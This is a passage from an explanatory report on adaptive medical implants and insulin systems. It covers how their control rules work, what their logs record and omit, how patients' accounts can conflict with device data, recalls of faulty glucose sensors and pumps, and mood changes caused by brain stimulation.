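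Movement can cause the opposite error from the masking described above, because it can add electrical noise, called an artifact, that the implant counts as beta power. In the example, suppose the patient's levodopa is working well and her true beta power is 200 units, but involuntary movements add 350. The implant measures 550 and raises the current when it should lower it. The extra current can worsen the involuntary movements, which then add more noise. Starting from 2.2 milliamps, the current reaches the upper limit in two and a half minutes and stays there as long as the noise keeps the signal high.

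Busch and colleagues call this kind of failure maladaptation. Four of their eight patients had periods of dyskinesia during the adjustment phase even though the current was following the signal as intended, so the team suspected artifacts. They confirmed this in one patient by recording during a walk. The measured power rose, mostly because of artifacts, and the current rose with it. In response, they used only the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper limit on the current, and lengthened the onset time to 3.6 seconds. A longer onset time filters out brief spikes but not noise that keeps the signal high continuously.

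The protections in existing devices are mainly smoothing, limits on the current and pauses after a change. Koeglsperger and colleagues consider these insufficient against movement artifacts and want studies of how common such artifacts are in everyday life. Interference could also come from a second stimulator. According to the FDA's summary, one stimulator could pick up the other's pulses and adjust its current in response. Medtronic did not study this arrangement in the trial, and under the label, clinicians should not use the adaptive mode in patients with more than one implanted stimulator.

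### From thresholds to learned rules

RNS also compares brain activity with values chosen by a physician, but its detectors measure more complicated features of the signal. One feature, line length, adds up the differences between successive samples, so it grows when a trace becomes taller or more jagged. The detector compares the recent line length with a longer-running average. Suppose the physician sets the threshold at 50% above that average. If the average is 100, a reading of 160 triggers stimulation, but if the average has drifted up to 120, the threshold is 180 and the same reading doesn't trigger it. Although the arithmetic is easy, a physician would struggle to predict by eye which stretches of a recording meet the criteria.

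Predictive insulin controllers respond to forecast glucose levels as well as the latest reading. Suppose two people both have a glucose level of 150 milligrams per deciliter, but one person's level is steady and the other's is falling by 2 a minute. A straight-line forecast puts the second person at 90 in half an hour, so a predictive controller may give extra insulin to the first person and withhold it from the second. Commercial systems use more elaborate forecasts. In model predictive control, a common method, the algorithm tests possible doses on a mathematical model of the user, picks the series of doses with the best forecast, delivers the first one, and repeats the process at the next reading. The user can see the glucose level, but not all the estimates in the model, such as how much earlier insulin has yet to act.

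A linear classifier is one of the simplest learned rules. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a cutoff. To detect walking from two brain rhythms, it might calculate 3 × (power of rhythm A) − 2 × (power of rhythm B) and classify anything above 1 as walking. With powers of 0.8 and 0.4, the total is 1.6, so it classifies the person as walking. Researchers fit the weights to recordings of people walking and sitting. Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research-only implant, can run this type of classifier.

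*Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments that time stimulation to walking. In five people with Parkinson's disease, Doris Wang's team programmed classifiers on the implant to increase stimulation on one side of the brain while the opposite leg swung forward. Participants fell less often than with continuous stimulation, and their general motor control did not get worse. Eduardo Moraud's team worked with three people and used brain signals to distinguish sitting, standing and walking. When signal power rose during walking, their algorithm lowered the current to a level that suited walking. The standard beta rule raises the current when power rises, so the direction of the response depends on what the designers took the signal to mean.

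Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a nonlinear step between layers. The effect of one input therefore depends on the values of the others, and a clinician usually cannot tell what a single weight does by looking at it. Reinforcement learning improves a rule by trial and error, using a score for the results. A score based only on beta power would not penalize settings that harm the patient's speech or mood. Trial and error also means trying some settings that turn out to be worse, which is easier to accept in a simulation than in a person.

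| Rule | Where its numbers come from | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One or two beta thresholds for adaptive DBS | A clinician, using the patient's recordings | Clinical use |
| RNS detectors | A physician, using the patient's recordings | Clinical use |
| Predictive control of insulin | The manufacturer's model and the user's own data | Clinical use |
| Classifier that times DBS to walking | Fitting to recordings | Experimental |
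| Neural network or reinforcement learning that controls DBS | Training on data or by trial and error | Experimental |

In April 2026, Koeglsperger and colleagues listed AI-driven adaptive control among the longer-term goals for DBS. Researchers have also tried using neural networks and reinforcement learning to control insulin delivery, though much of this work has been in simulated patients.

A rule can be based on data without being learned. The Berlin team started with thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each patient's daytime beta power, as the manufacturer advises. These thresholds come from data, but a clinician can say what each one means and change it for a stated reason. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, point out that automated signal processing need not involve machine learning either, and that closed-loop devices may or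 may not contain it.

Learned rules also differ in whether they keep learning during use. Engineers can train a model on a computer, freeze its parameters and load it into a device, where it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Koeglsperger and colleagues see such models as a possible option for DBS because they need relatively little computation once in use. A frozen neural network may be very hard to understand, but testers can at least examine the version that patients will receive. If the rule keeps learning inside the patient, it may come to differ from the version they tested.

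### Where opacity comes from

Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, apply earlier work on the ethics of algorithms to systems that translate brain activity into commands for a device. They treat an algorithm's output as evidence for a conclusion, such as that the user is in a certain state of mind, and describe three ways that evidence can be defective. It may be inscrutable, meaning people cannot follow how it leads to the conclusion. It may be inconclusive, because it rests on a correlation and leaves some uncertainty. Or it may be misguided, because of flaws in the data or biases in the design.

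Anyone who has the settings and the signal can easily follow the dual-threshold rule, so its evidence is not inscrutable. But the evidence is inconclusive, because low beta power can mean that a dose of levodopa is working or that the patient is napping. It can also be misguided, as it was when the Berlin team relied on clinic recordings that did not match a patient's signal at home.

Wolkenstein and colleagues trace inscrutability to deliberate hiding, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the algorithm. Complexity is the hardest of these to remove. They note that some machine-learning algorithms are opaque even to experts, so technical training would do little to help a patient understand them.

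Trade secrecy can hide even a simple rule. A company may describe its insulin controller in general terms but keep the equations or some parameters secret. Disclosure would solve that problem. The developers of Loop, an automated insulin system, publish their code, so independent engineers can check what it does. Wolkenstein and colleagues doubt that open code makes an algorithm more transparent to its users, who rarely work on the code. Users could still benefit indirectly if an expert found a fault.

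Some information is missing because nobody recorded it. A clinician who reads "dual threshold" in a patient's chart learns little without the settings. The trial used onset times of 1.2 to 2 seconds for this mode, but the approved device allows onset times from zero to six minutes.

Different methods of choosing thresholds can also give different values. Koeglsperger and colleagues illustrate a method that places the thresholds 20% of the signal's range inside its highest and lowest values. For a signal that ranges from 200 to 1,000 units, the thresholds would be 360 and 840. Thresholds set at the 25th and 75th percentiles might be 240 and 420 if the same signal spends most of the day near the bottom of its range. A neurologist who takes over the patient's care needs to know which method a colleague used and why the colleague later departed from it. The device's records may show when a setting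 changed but not why.

A rule can also be public and well documented while the meaning of its input remains uncertain. Across patients, beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation in motor symptom severity, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues. They add that this figure does not directly measure how well beta power tracks one person's symptoms from moment to moment, which is what adaptive DBS relies on. Beta activity is linked less strongly to tremor than to stiffness and slowness, and its links to mood and sleep are inconsistent.

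In some patients the device follows slower alpha activity, from 8 to 12 hertz, instead of beta activity. In ADAPT-PD, 31% of the usable peaks that clinicians found when patients were off medication were in the alpha band. Alpha peaks were much more common in the globus pallidus than in the subthalamic nucleus, the two brain regions that surgeons target. Stanslaski and colleagues say that the clinical significance of this difference needs further study. Examining the device's code could not settle the question, because the missing knowledge is about the brain.

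Finally, a rule may change after a patient starts using the device, so earlier knowledge of it goes out of date. Clinicians change thresholds and limits at follow-up visits. Manufacturers can change the software, and the FDA's 2025 approval covered a way to update the firmware of Percept PC stimulators already in patients. Regulators treat such updates differently depending on what they alter. Some insulin pumps adjust themselves. Insulet's Omnipod 5 recalculates its baseline for automated insulin from the user's recent daily totals each time the user changes the pod. Even if the rule stays the same, the signal can drift until the thresholds no longer match the patient's symptoms.

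Wolkenstein and colleagues also argue that opacity may matter less in brain-computer interfaces than in credit scoring, partly because the algorithms use a narrow set of data and can produce only a limited range of results. That is true of adaptive DBS, where the final gap between the upper and lower limits averaged 0.58 milliamps in the Berlin patients who kept it. Their other reason is that the person who uses the algorithm is also the person it affects, whereas a bank uses a credit algorithm on other people. This is less reassuring for a stimulator, because a patient cannot see the current fall to 2.2 milliamps the way a person steering a wheelchair with brain signals can see it turn the wrong way. Wolkenstein and colleagues accept that users may find an algorithm's behavior surprising, and they recommend giving the user a veto. The pause button on the DBS handset provides one, but the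 patient needs a reason to press it.

The published threshold rule is the same for everyone who uses a given mode, but its effect on each person depends on how strong their beta peak is, how much noise the electrodes pick up during a walk, and how far the signal drifts from week to week. Busch and colleagues therefore advise recording the signal at home for several days before choosing thresholds, then testing the adaptive mode in the clinic for side effects, including any caused by artifacts. They still expect to revise the settings over repeated visits.

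## What can clinicians and patients see of what the device did?

An adaptive device measures far more than it stores. For the two brain implants, clinicians usually review a summary or a small sample of the past weeks' data, in a format the manufacturer chose. Insulin systems keep a fuller record and show much of it to the user.

### Adaptive DBS

At home, the Percept stimulator stores the brain signal as ten-minute averages, according to Stanslaski and colleagues. In the single-threshold mode, which measures the signal every 100 milliseconds, each average combines about 6,000 measurements. The stimulator keeps these averages for up to 60 days. Participants in ADAPT-PD's long-term follow-up had four scheduled visits in about ten months. If the visits were evenly spaced, they were about 75 days apart, and the record of the first two weeks after one visit would have been gone by the next unless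 somebody retrieved the data in between.

Averaging also hides the changes that the rule responds to. For the patient in the earlier example, whose thresholds were 250 and 500 units, a stored average of 400 could come from a steady signal of 400, which would leave the current unchanged. It could also come from five minutes at 200 and five at 600, which would make the current fall and then rise. The timeline that clinicians review also plots the current, which helps in the slow dual-threshold mode, but in the single-threshold mode the current can rise and fall dozens of times in ten minutes.

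Clinicians can see more detail at appointments. As they change the settings, a live display shows the signal and the current. They can also see what percentage of each day the signal spent above, below or between the thresholds, so they could tell if it hardly ever crosses a threshold.

The patient can add to the record by marking up to four kinds of event, such as a bout of dyskinesia. The stimulator then saves a 30-second snapshot of the signal's strength at frequencies up to 100 hertz. This gives the clinician detail from the moment of the symptom, but only if the patient noticed and marked it.

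### Six minutes of brain activity

*A Rational Approach to Understanding and Evaluating Responsive Neurostimulation* (Sisterson, Wozny and colleagues, 2020) audited the records of 12 people with RNS implants at the University of Pittsburgh, covering almost 200 months of use. Their implants had room for only about four 90-second recordings, or six minutes in total. A newer model has room for twice as much. The implant also keeps logs that are less detailed but more complete.

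| Record | What it contains | Limit | Median share of events included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | Up to four channels of brain activity, with the times of detections and stimulation | New recordings replace old ones after about four | 0.6% |
| Event list | Start of each episode, patterns detected and stimulation given | New events are lost after about 700 | 80% |
| History | Hourly counts for 180 days, daily counts for ten years | Loses data after 255 events in an hour | 100% |
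| Activity log | Totals since the last download | Unlikely to lose anything | Benchmark for the others |

The limits bias the records toward opposite ends of the period between downloads. Recordings tend to come from the last hours, because new ones replace old ones. Entries in the event list tend to come from the first hours, because the list stops accepting them when it is full. Patients in the audit averaged 39.5 events an hour, which would fill the list in less than 18 hours, and the median time between downloads was 24 hours.

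Clinicians can also reserve space for recordings with a particular trigger, such as use of the magnet. According to NeuroPace's *RNS System Programming Manual*, only a newer recording with the same trigger can replace a reserved one. This protects recordings of rare events, but the stored recordings may not reflect how often each type of event occurred.

Suppose an implant detects two patterns, A and B, and a clinician reviews 50 recordings of each. The clinician agrees with the detector in 90% of the A recordings and 50% of the B recordings, so the detector seems to be right 70% of the time. But if pattern B caused 80% of all detections in the history, weighting each pattern by its share of detections gives a better estimate of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

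Sisterson and colleagues made this kind of correction for each period between changes of settings. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, while average sensitivity, the share of seizure patterns that the detector caught, rose from 52% to 68%. In individual periods the correction could raise or lower the estimates, so a clinician cannot easily allow for the bias. Someone who relies on the recordings alone may change a detector that works well or keep one that works badly. Even the correction cannot recover seizures that the implant neither detected nor happened to record.

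The counts are more complete than the recordings but harder to interpret. *State-dependent effects of responsive neurostimulation depend on seizure localization*, a study of data from the RNS trials, used counts of "long episodes" (detected activity that lasts beyond a set time) as a stand-in for seizures. It included only periods when the detection settings stayed the same and more than 90% of the long episodes matched seizures in the recordings. If a clinic makes a detector less sensitive and then sees fewer episodes, it cannot tell from the count whether the patient is having fewer seizures.

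Even the dates of such changes can be missing. Sisterson and colleagues found that new settings might not appear in NeuroPace's database if the programming laptop had not uploaded them properly. Clinicians need these dates to connect a new symptom with a change of settings.

### Knowing what happened and knowing why

Automated insulin delivery systems provide a much fuller record. The pump or a phone typically shows glucose readings, recent doses and an estimate of the insulin still active in the body. The system also stores the readings, which users can send to the clinic through an online portal. Clinics often review a standard chart that combines two weeks of readings into a single 24-hour day. The chart shows clearly when glucose drops at 3 a.m. every night, but a single bad night may not show in the median.

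All these logs mainly record what the device did. To work out why, a clinician also needs the rule, the settings in force at the time, and the signal at the resolution the rule used. Adaptive DBS does not store the signal at that resolution when the patient is at home. Even a complete record would show only that the signal crossed a threshold, not whether the patient was asleep, walking or waiting for a tablet to work. If the rule was learned, the clinician would also need the exact version of the model.

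The Pittsburgh audit shows that knowing the order of events may not reveal their cause. In three of 71 periods between changes of settings, detection and stimulation came, on average, shortly before the seizure pattern began. Sisterson and colleagues suggest that stimulation after a false alarm may have set off the seizure activity. They add that such activity does not always produce symptoms, and that triggering it early could be one way the treatment works. Another possibility, also consistent with the timestamps, is that the detector responded to early signs that the human reviewer did not mark.

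Some do-it-yourself insulin systems record part of the reason for each decision. OpenAPS, a design that people with diabetes made public in 2015, saves a short line of text with each decision, including the forecast glucose level and the resulting change in insulin. A user who wakes up with low glucose can check whether the algorithm had forecast the fall. The text doesn't protect against a false sensor reading, because the recorded reason would look sensible even if the dose was based on the wrong number.

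### Misread pacemakers

Cardiologists have worked with automatic implants for decades and still have trouble telling programmed behavior from a fault. The evidence is mostly case reports, which show how confusion arises but not how often. Outright failure is rare. *Wide Complex Irregular Rhythm in a Paced Patient* cites a study in which the yearly rate of pacemaker replacement for malfunction fell from 0.9% in 1993 to 0.14% in 2002. A strange heart tracing may therefore have another cause, such as a feature working as designed.

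*Resynchronization Therapy During Sustained Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a patient whose lower heart chambers were racing by themselves while a programmed feature of the implant added a pulse to each beat it sensed. The electrocardiogram (ECG) showed a pacing spike before each beat, as though the device was driving the fast rhythm. The implant's own markers, which label each beat as sensed or paced, suggested that the heart was starting the beats itself. The case report warns that as manufacturers add algorithms, the ECG alone becomes a worse guide to what the device and the heart are doing.

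A pacemaker that works normally can also cause symptoms. *'Hitting a brick wall'* (Gupta, Cole and colleagues, 2025) describes a 59-year-old man who suddenly ran out of strength during exertion, years after he received his pacemaker. His doctors read the device's data while he exercised to look for the cause. In *Logic Analysis of Arrhythmia Triggered by Pacemaker Special Functions*, doctors treated an abnormal rhythm by turning off a feature meant to prevent abnormal rhythms. They also prescribed a heart drug for a month, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from turning off the feature.

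The device's log can be wrong. *Atrial tachycardia misinterpreted as ventricular high‐rate event in a patient* (Deshpande and Udyavar, 2021) describes a pacemaker that logged a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers as one in the lower chambers. Some of the upper-chamber beats fell in a brief interval when the device ignores signals from those chambers, so it also did not switch to the mode intended for such rhythms. The doctors shortened the interval, and the patient had no symptoms at follow-up.

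Pacemaker markers show how the device classified each beat, which is closer to a record of why it acted than anything the Percept stores at home. A clinician who knows the programmed features can often use the markers to work out why the device acted as it did. But the markers come from the same sensing that controls the treatment, so when the sensing is wrong, the markers are likely to be wrong in the same way. The doctors in these cases needed a second source, such as an ECG or a test during the activity that brought on the symptom.

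### When the patient and the record disagree

Before implants could record brain activity over years, doctors judged epilepsy treatment mainly by the seizures that patients reported. Recordings can improve on those reports. *Antiepileptic drug optimization using ambulatory electrocorticographic data from an implanted brain‐responsive neurostimulator* (Tjong and Peng, 2020) describes a 31-year-old man whose disabling seizures subsided after his doctors used recordings to choose his drugs and doses.

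The implant's recordings also create a new problem when they conflict with what the patient says. Vikram Rao and Manu Hegde, epilepsy specialists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), presented cases from their clinics at a seminar described in UCSF Decision Lab's *New ethical concerns in responsive neurostimulation* (2020). Much of the discussion was about the value of the implant's data and how to manage them, including how to weigh a patient's own account of seizures against the recordings. *New Ethical and Clinical Challenges in "Closed-Loop" Neuromodulation* (2021), also based on cases from a single center, identifies the burden on clinicians and access to the data as further problems, and predicts similar ones with neurotechnology for other diseases.

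Nguyen, Ivanisevic and colleagues (2025) describe such a conflict in *A Dilemma*. A 37-year-old man with an RNS implant, who took three epilepsy drugs, had reported no seizures since 2019, but his implant kept recording seizure activity. Doctors admitted him to hospital and compared the implant's data with continuous video and scalp recordings. The scalp electrodes also picked up brief bursts of activity, mostly on the left side, though fewer than the implant did. Tests showed impairment in several areas of cognition. Seizures, the drugs or the epilepsy he had had since he was three could each have contributed. The case matters beyond his treatment because the amount of seizure activity doctors consider acceptable affects the restrictions they place on patients.

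The patient's account can also reveal something the detector was not set to find. *Responsive neurostimulation detections* describes a 35-year-old woman who saw her doctors about headaches and more frequent seizures. Her doctors recognized only after a delay that her seizures were starting in a new pattern. RNS detectors look for patterns that clinicians choose in advance, and clinicians often leave the settings unchanged for long periods. A clinic that checked a report like hers only against the number of detections could wrongly conclude that the patient was mistaken.

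Patients' own records also have gaps. Patients in the Pittsburgh audit said they kept a seizure diary about half the time, and most seldom used the magnet to mark a seizure. The number of seizures they reported each month tended to rise with the number of seizure patterns in the recordings (a correlation of 0.61), but with so few patients, the result fell just short of statistical significance.

### Who reads the recordings

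A neurophysiologist on the Pittsburgh team reviewed all 14,394 stored recordings. At 90 seconds each, they add up to 360 hours of brain activity, or about 1.8 hours per patient per month. An expert can skim much faster than real time, but a clinic with 50 similar patients would have about 90 hours of recordings to review each month. In ordinary care, the team adjusted the implants based mainly on summary counts and patient interviews.

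Slides on RNS published by the US National Academies list the learning curve for doctors, dependence on clinical engineers and poor billing among the obstacles to its use. NeuroPace's *Monitor Patients Remotely* says doctors can bill for reviewing recordings remotely under an established code. Both can be true, since a billing code does not guarantee that the payment covers the time. Martha Morrell, NeuroPace's chief medical officer, told NeurologyLive that the challenge was to condense the data into something people could understand and act on. The company's ECoG Assistant does some of this by picking out recordings for closer review. This may save a great deal of time, but it also means that a learned rule influences which recordings the clinician examines closely.

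Doctors often depend on the manufacturer's staff to interpret the device's data. For *Living with Brain Data*, Zhu and Marathe (2025) interviewed 17 American patients and caregivers, 13 of whom had an RNS implant or cared for someone who did. Interviewees described appointments at which an engineer from the company reviewed the data with the doctor and suggested new settings. The doctor usually agreed, and the engineer entered them. Several interviewees were glad to have another expert in the room. One of them, Tyler, wondered whether his doctor knew what they were doing. This arrangement makes up for a gap in the doctor's knowledge, but it requires the manufacturer's engineer to be available whenever the settings need to change.

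### Who can open the data

RNS patients collect and upload their implant's data but cannot see it. They hold a wand over the implant, ideally every day, to copy the data to a special laptop before the implant overwrites it. They then connect the laptop to a router by cable and upload the data to NeuroPace's database. The company tells patients that "only your doctor can access your data". The interviewees had to wait for appointments, two to four months apart, to find out what the implant had recorded. "Why wouldn't my RNS tell me?" asked Tyler, who does not always know when he has had a seizure.

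The cable was an obstacle because older people and people on low incomes rarely had wired internet at home, so some of them could upload only by bringing the laptop to the clinic. One woman waited for her roommates to go to work before using the router, because their arguments made her anxious. A clinic that relies on uploads to spot trouble between visits will spot less of it in patients like these.

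Giving patients all of the device's data has risks. The average patient in the Pittsburgh audit had nearly 950 logged events a day, far more than the seizures anyone reported, so a raw count could frighten people needlessly. Some interviewees accepted that patients might panic or misuse the data. They mostly wanted something simpler, such as an alert after a seizure or a weekly summary of whether things were getting better or worse. Zhu and Marathe also cite earlier research on heart monitors, in which patients became anxious when the device detected episodes that they had not felt and that busy clinicians could not explain in detail.

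People with diabetes have done more than other patients to get access to their own data. Nightscout, free software that parents of children with type 1 diabetes helped to create, sends readings from a glucose sensor to a website or phone, so a parent at work can follow the glucose levels of a child at school. A study by Kaziunas and colleagues, which Zhu and Marathe summarize, found that Nightscout helped parents understand their child's condition better, but also gave them more work and caused friction with their children over privacy and independence. The developers of OpenAPS and Loop also published their dosing algorithms, so users can compare a dose with the published rule.

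It is harder for patients to get data from brain and heart implants in this way, because the devices use the manufacturer's own radio link and data format. Hugo Campos, an American with an implanted defibrillator, has campaigned for years to get the data from his device directly. In 2015 he was among the petitioners who won an exemption from US copyright law for patients who bypass digital locks to read their own implants' data. The exemption did not require manufacturers to make the data readable.

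### Whose knowledge counts

Access to data would not help a patient whose clinician disregards what the patient says about it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that such disregard weakens control, because treatment cannot reflect reasons that never reach anyone who can act on them. Patients' reasons may go unheard if others give their word less credibility than it deserves, which philosophers call epistemic injustice.

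The paper's main example is NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioid painkillers. The company has not fully disclosed what goes into the score. Critics say patients get a higher risk score if they travel far to a pharmacy, which people in rural areas often have to do. In one case, a hospital discharged a woman because her score was high. She had endometriosis, a painful disorder in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows outside it. Her score turned out to include medicine prescribed for her pet. She could have helped to clear this up, but nobody gave her the chance.

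Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways a patient's knowledge gets lost. Clinicians may treat the patient as a source of measurements rather than as someone with something to tell them. Patients who are repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in their ability to contribute. Others remain confident but keep quiet because they expect no one to listen. The evidence is best for the first, which the endometriosis case illustrates directly. For the other two, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio rely more on theory and on what they consider plausible.

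Clinicians can lose control too. A doctor is formally free to ignore a NarxCare score, but one who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks legal liability and even the loss of their license. The safest course for the doctor is therefore to follow the score, whatever they know about the patient.

An RNS recording measures brain activity, whereas a NarxCare score predicts a person's behavior. The patient may be unable to contradict the recording, because seizures can happen during sleep or impair awareness and memory. Nguyen and colleagues' patient could sincerely report no seizures and be wrong, so his doctors did not treat him unjustly by investigating. But they could not decide what to do next from the recording alone. If they increased his medication, he would have to live with the side effects in return for a benefit he might never notice. He knew things that mattered to that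 choice, such as how he was coping with the three drugs he already took.

The patient's word deserves more weight when the patient reports seizures that the implant did not detect. On the Pittsburgh team's corrected figures, detectors caught 68% of seizure patterns on average. When seizures start in a new pattern, misses are not independent, and a detector that misses the first seizure may well miss them all. A clinician who assumed independence would put the chance of three misses in a row at only about 3% (0.32 × 0.32 × 0.32), and might doubt a patient who reported three undetected seizures. The clinician therefore needs to ask what the detector was set to find before treating the lack of detections as evidence against the patient.

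Some harms appear in neither the device's log nor the patient's report. Sean, another of Zhu and Marathe's interviewees, had not noticed any change in his mood after he got his implant, but his children told him he was grumpy all the time. An RNS log does not record mood, so his doctor could learn of the change only if the family brought it up or somebody asked them.

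## How soon do people notice that the device is doing harm?

Harm from a device can go unnoticed for three reasons, and more than one may apply in a single case. The effect may appear long after the change in treatment that caused it, so longer follow-up helps. The patient may be unable to feel the effect, in which case a reliable measurement helps. Or the effect may impair the judgment the patient would need to recognize it, as when stimulation makes someone reckless and sure that they are fine, and then somebody else usually has to notice.

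### Late effects

Stimulation can stop a tremor within seconds, but its effects on mood may take weeks to develop. Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, followed ten people with severe depression for 24 weeks after their stimulators were turned on. A psychiatrist saw them every week and could raise the voltage. Depression scores did not change consistently in the week after an increase, so a doctor could not have told from the score at that point whether the higher voltage was helping.

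In five patients who recovered in the typical way, a beta rhythm on the left side of the brain was weaker during the first month of stimulation than before stimulation began. By the sixth month, it was stronger than before stimulation, so extrapolating from the first month would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

These patients had fixed settings, so their doctors at least knew the date of each change. An adaptive device may change the current many times a day while a mood change builds up over weeks, so no single adjustment is the obvious cause. The mood change may depend on the average current over a month, or on the hours spent near the upper limit, and a clinician would have to look for these deliberately.

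### Low blood sugar without symptoms

When glucose falls, the body normally releases adrenaline, which causes shaking, sweating and a pounding heart. If glucose falls further, the brain gets too little of it, which causes confusion and eventually seizures or unconsciousness. In people who often have low glucose, the adrenaline response weakens and begins at a lower glucose level, a condition called impaired awareness of hypoglycemia.

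Suppose a woman gets warning symptoms such as shaking when her glucose drops to 60 milligrams per deciliter, her thinking suffers below 50, and her glucose is falling by 1 milligram per deciliter a minute. She has ten minutes to eat some sugar while she can still think clearly. If repeated lows shift her warning symptoms to 45, she will already be confused when the shaking starts and may not understand what it means.

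Automated insulin delivery can help such people a great deal by preventing some lows and sounding an alarm for lows they can no longer feel. But the alarm relies on the same glucose sensor that the system uses to set the dose.

### False readings and false alarms

A faulty glucose sensor can cause harm while its readings look normal. Suppose a sensor always reads 70 too high, the algorithm aims for 110, and one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose by 50. When the true level is 110, the sensor shows 180. The algorithm calculates a correction of (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units, which lowers the true level by 70, to a dangerous 40. The display now shows the target of 110, so an alarm set to sound at 70 doesn't go off. A real system would spread out the insulin and limit the dose, but it would still move glucose toward the wrong level.

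If the sensor read 70 too low, the same algorithm would hold the true glucose level near 180 while the display showed 110. A larger error could make the algorithm suspend insulin.

Abbott has recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors for both kinds of fault. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* (2024) warned that a small number of sensors could read falsely high, which could lead to severe low blood sugar. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths.

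The later recall was much larger. On November 24, 2025, Abbott wrote to customers that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* says that such readings, if undetected over an extended period, may lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. The agency issued a public alert on December 2 and gave the recall its most serious classification on February 4, 2026. The first alert, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, listed 736 serious injuries and seven deaths as of November 14. By January 7, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and still seven deaths. According to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, the problem affected about 3 million sensors, and about 60 of the injuries known by early December, but none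 of the deaths, had happened in the United States.

The FDA describes harm that occurs through the user's own decisions. An automated pump that relied on the same sensor reading could withhold insulin without the user deciding anything. The agency's instructions cover people who use the sensor with a connected insulin device, but its injury totals do not show how many of the injured were using one.

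A November 2026 recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps involved a different failure. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), these pumps may wrongly detect a blockage in the flow of insulin, sound an alarm and suspend delivery. Insulin stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment, so the alarm is little help to someone who sleeps through it. After repeated false alarms, a user may also begin to restart the pump without checking for a blockage, and so miss a real one.

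| Fault | Likely effect on automated insulin | Injuries reported | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high (2024 recall) | Too much | 2 | 0 |
| Sensor reads too low (2025 recall) | Too little | 860 serious, as of January 7, 2026 | 7 |
| Pump detects a blockage that is not there (2026 recall) | None until the user resumes it | 1,248 serious, as of October 28, 2026 | 0 |

The companies associated these reports with the faults, but the number of people exposed to each fault differed, so the table does not rank the faults by risk.

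In both sensor recalls, the FDA advised people to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms or, in the 2025 recall, their expectations. This advice is sensible, but it works worst for people with impaired awareness, who may have no symptoms to compare with the reading. High glucose is also easy to miss at first, because thirst and tiredness have many causes. Users could check a sensor's serial number on Abbott's website without having symptoms, but only after the company had found the fault. Until then, a routine finger-prick test was better protection, because users would do it whether or not anything seemed wrong.

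### When stimulation affects judgment

The most detailed evidence about impaired judgment comes from conventional, open-loop DBS for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons often place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure where areas involved in emotion lie close to those involved in movement. Current that spreads too far can make people impulsive. It can also cause hypomania, a milder form of mania with unusually elevated or irritable mood and high energy. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports elevated mood in about 4% to 15% of patients with electrodes there.

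A 73-year-old man with no psychiatric history had three brief episodes. He reported the first himself about a month after surgeons implanted his second electrode, telling the clinic that he had been impulsive at home and had felt "hyper" and "dramatic" since switching to a new group of settings. He improved when the left electrode went back to stimulating through a higher contact.

Ten months later, the clinic adjusted his settings because his tremor had worsened. He had been calm and quiet before the change, but fifteen minutes after it he was agitated and talkative, clapped loudly, and kicked and walked backward during a gait test. He could not stop laughing, but he denied feeling euphoric and did not recognize that he was being impulsive. Reducing the stimulation helped while he was in the clinic. He continued to behave impulsively at home, and he grabbed a waitress in a restaurant. The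 episode ended after a local neurologist changed the settings again.

Two weeks later, the team repeated the test on video. When they switched on the lower contact in the left electrode, he felt ecstatic, squatted in a corner and grabbed an examiner by the leg. He rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, up from 3 or 4 a few minutes earlier. But his score on a questionnaire about his current mood went from 43 to −4, where lower scores mean a better mood. So he could report his feelings fairly accurately, even though he didn't see his behavior as a problem. A short questionnaire might catch some episodes that a direct question would miss. The team had first suspected the right electrode, so even experts who could switch each contact on and off needed a careful test to find the cause.

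Other patients have recognized the change at once. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, in *I Miss Being Me* (2017), interviewed 17 Australians with DBS about how they saw themselves. One woman had set out to walk to her husband, a journey that would have taken days. She knew she was not herself because somebody had turned up her stimulator that day. "I knew it was fixable," she said. She also said she could do nothing about it at the time, so recognizing the problem and its cause did not give her control over her behavior.

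Another woman in the study felt so strong after surgery that she tried to move a pool table. She ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. She later blamed the stimulator for her confidence, but at the time she had simply felt well. A third woman developed mania and attempted suicide. Her children told her they did not recognize her. Gilbert and colleagues do not conclude that stimulation alone causes such estrangement. Of the 13 patients who felt that Parkinson's had intruded on their lives, eight reported some estrangement after surgery, while the four who did not feel that way reported none.

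Sometimes a doctor learns about a change in a patient's behavior only from a relative. Thomson et al. (2020) interviewed patients and their caregivers before surgery and about nine months after it. Of the nine patients they followed up, five had become more irritable, angry or frustrated, and three had become more impulsive or impatient. One caregiver went to an appointment and described behavior that the patient would have denied, and said that otherwise the neurologist "would have never have known". Changing the device's settings soon stopped the behavior.

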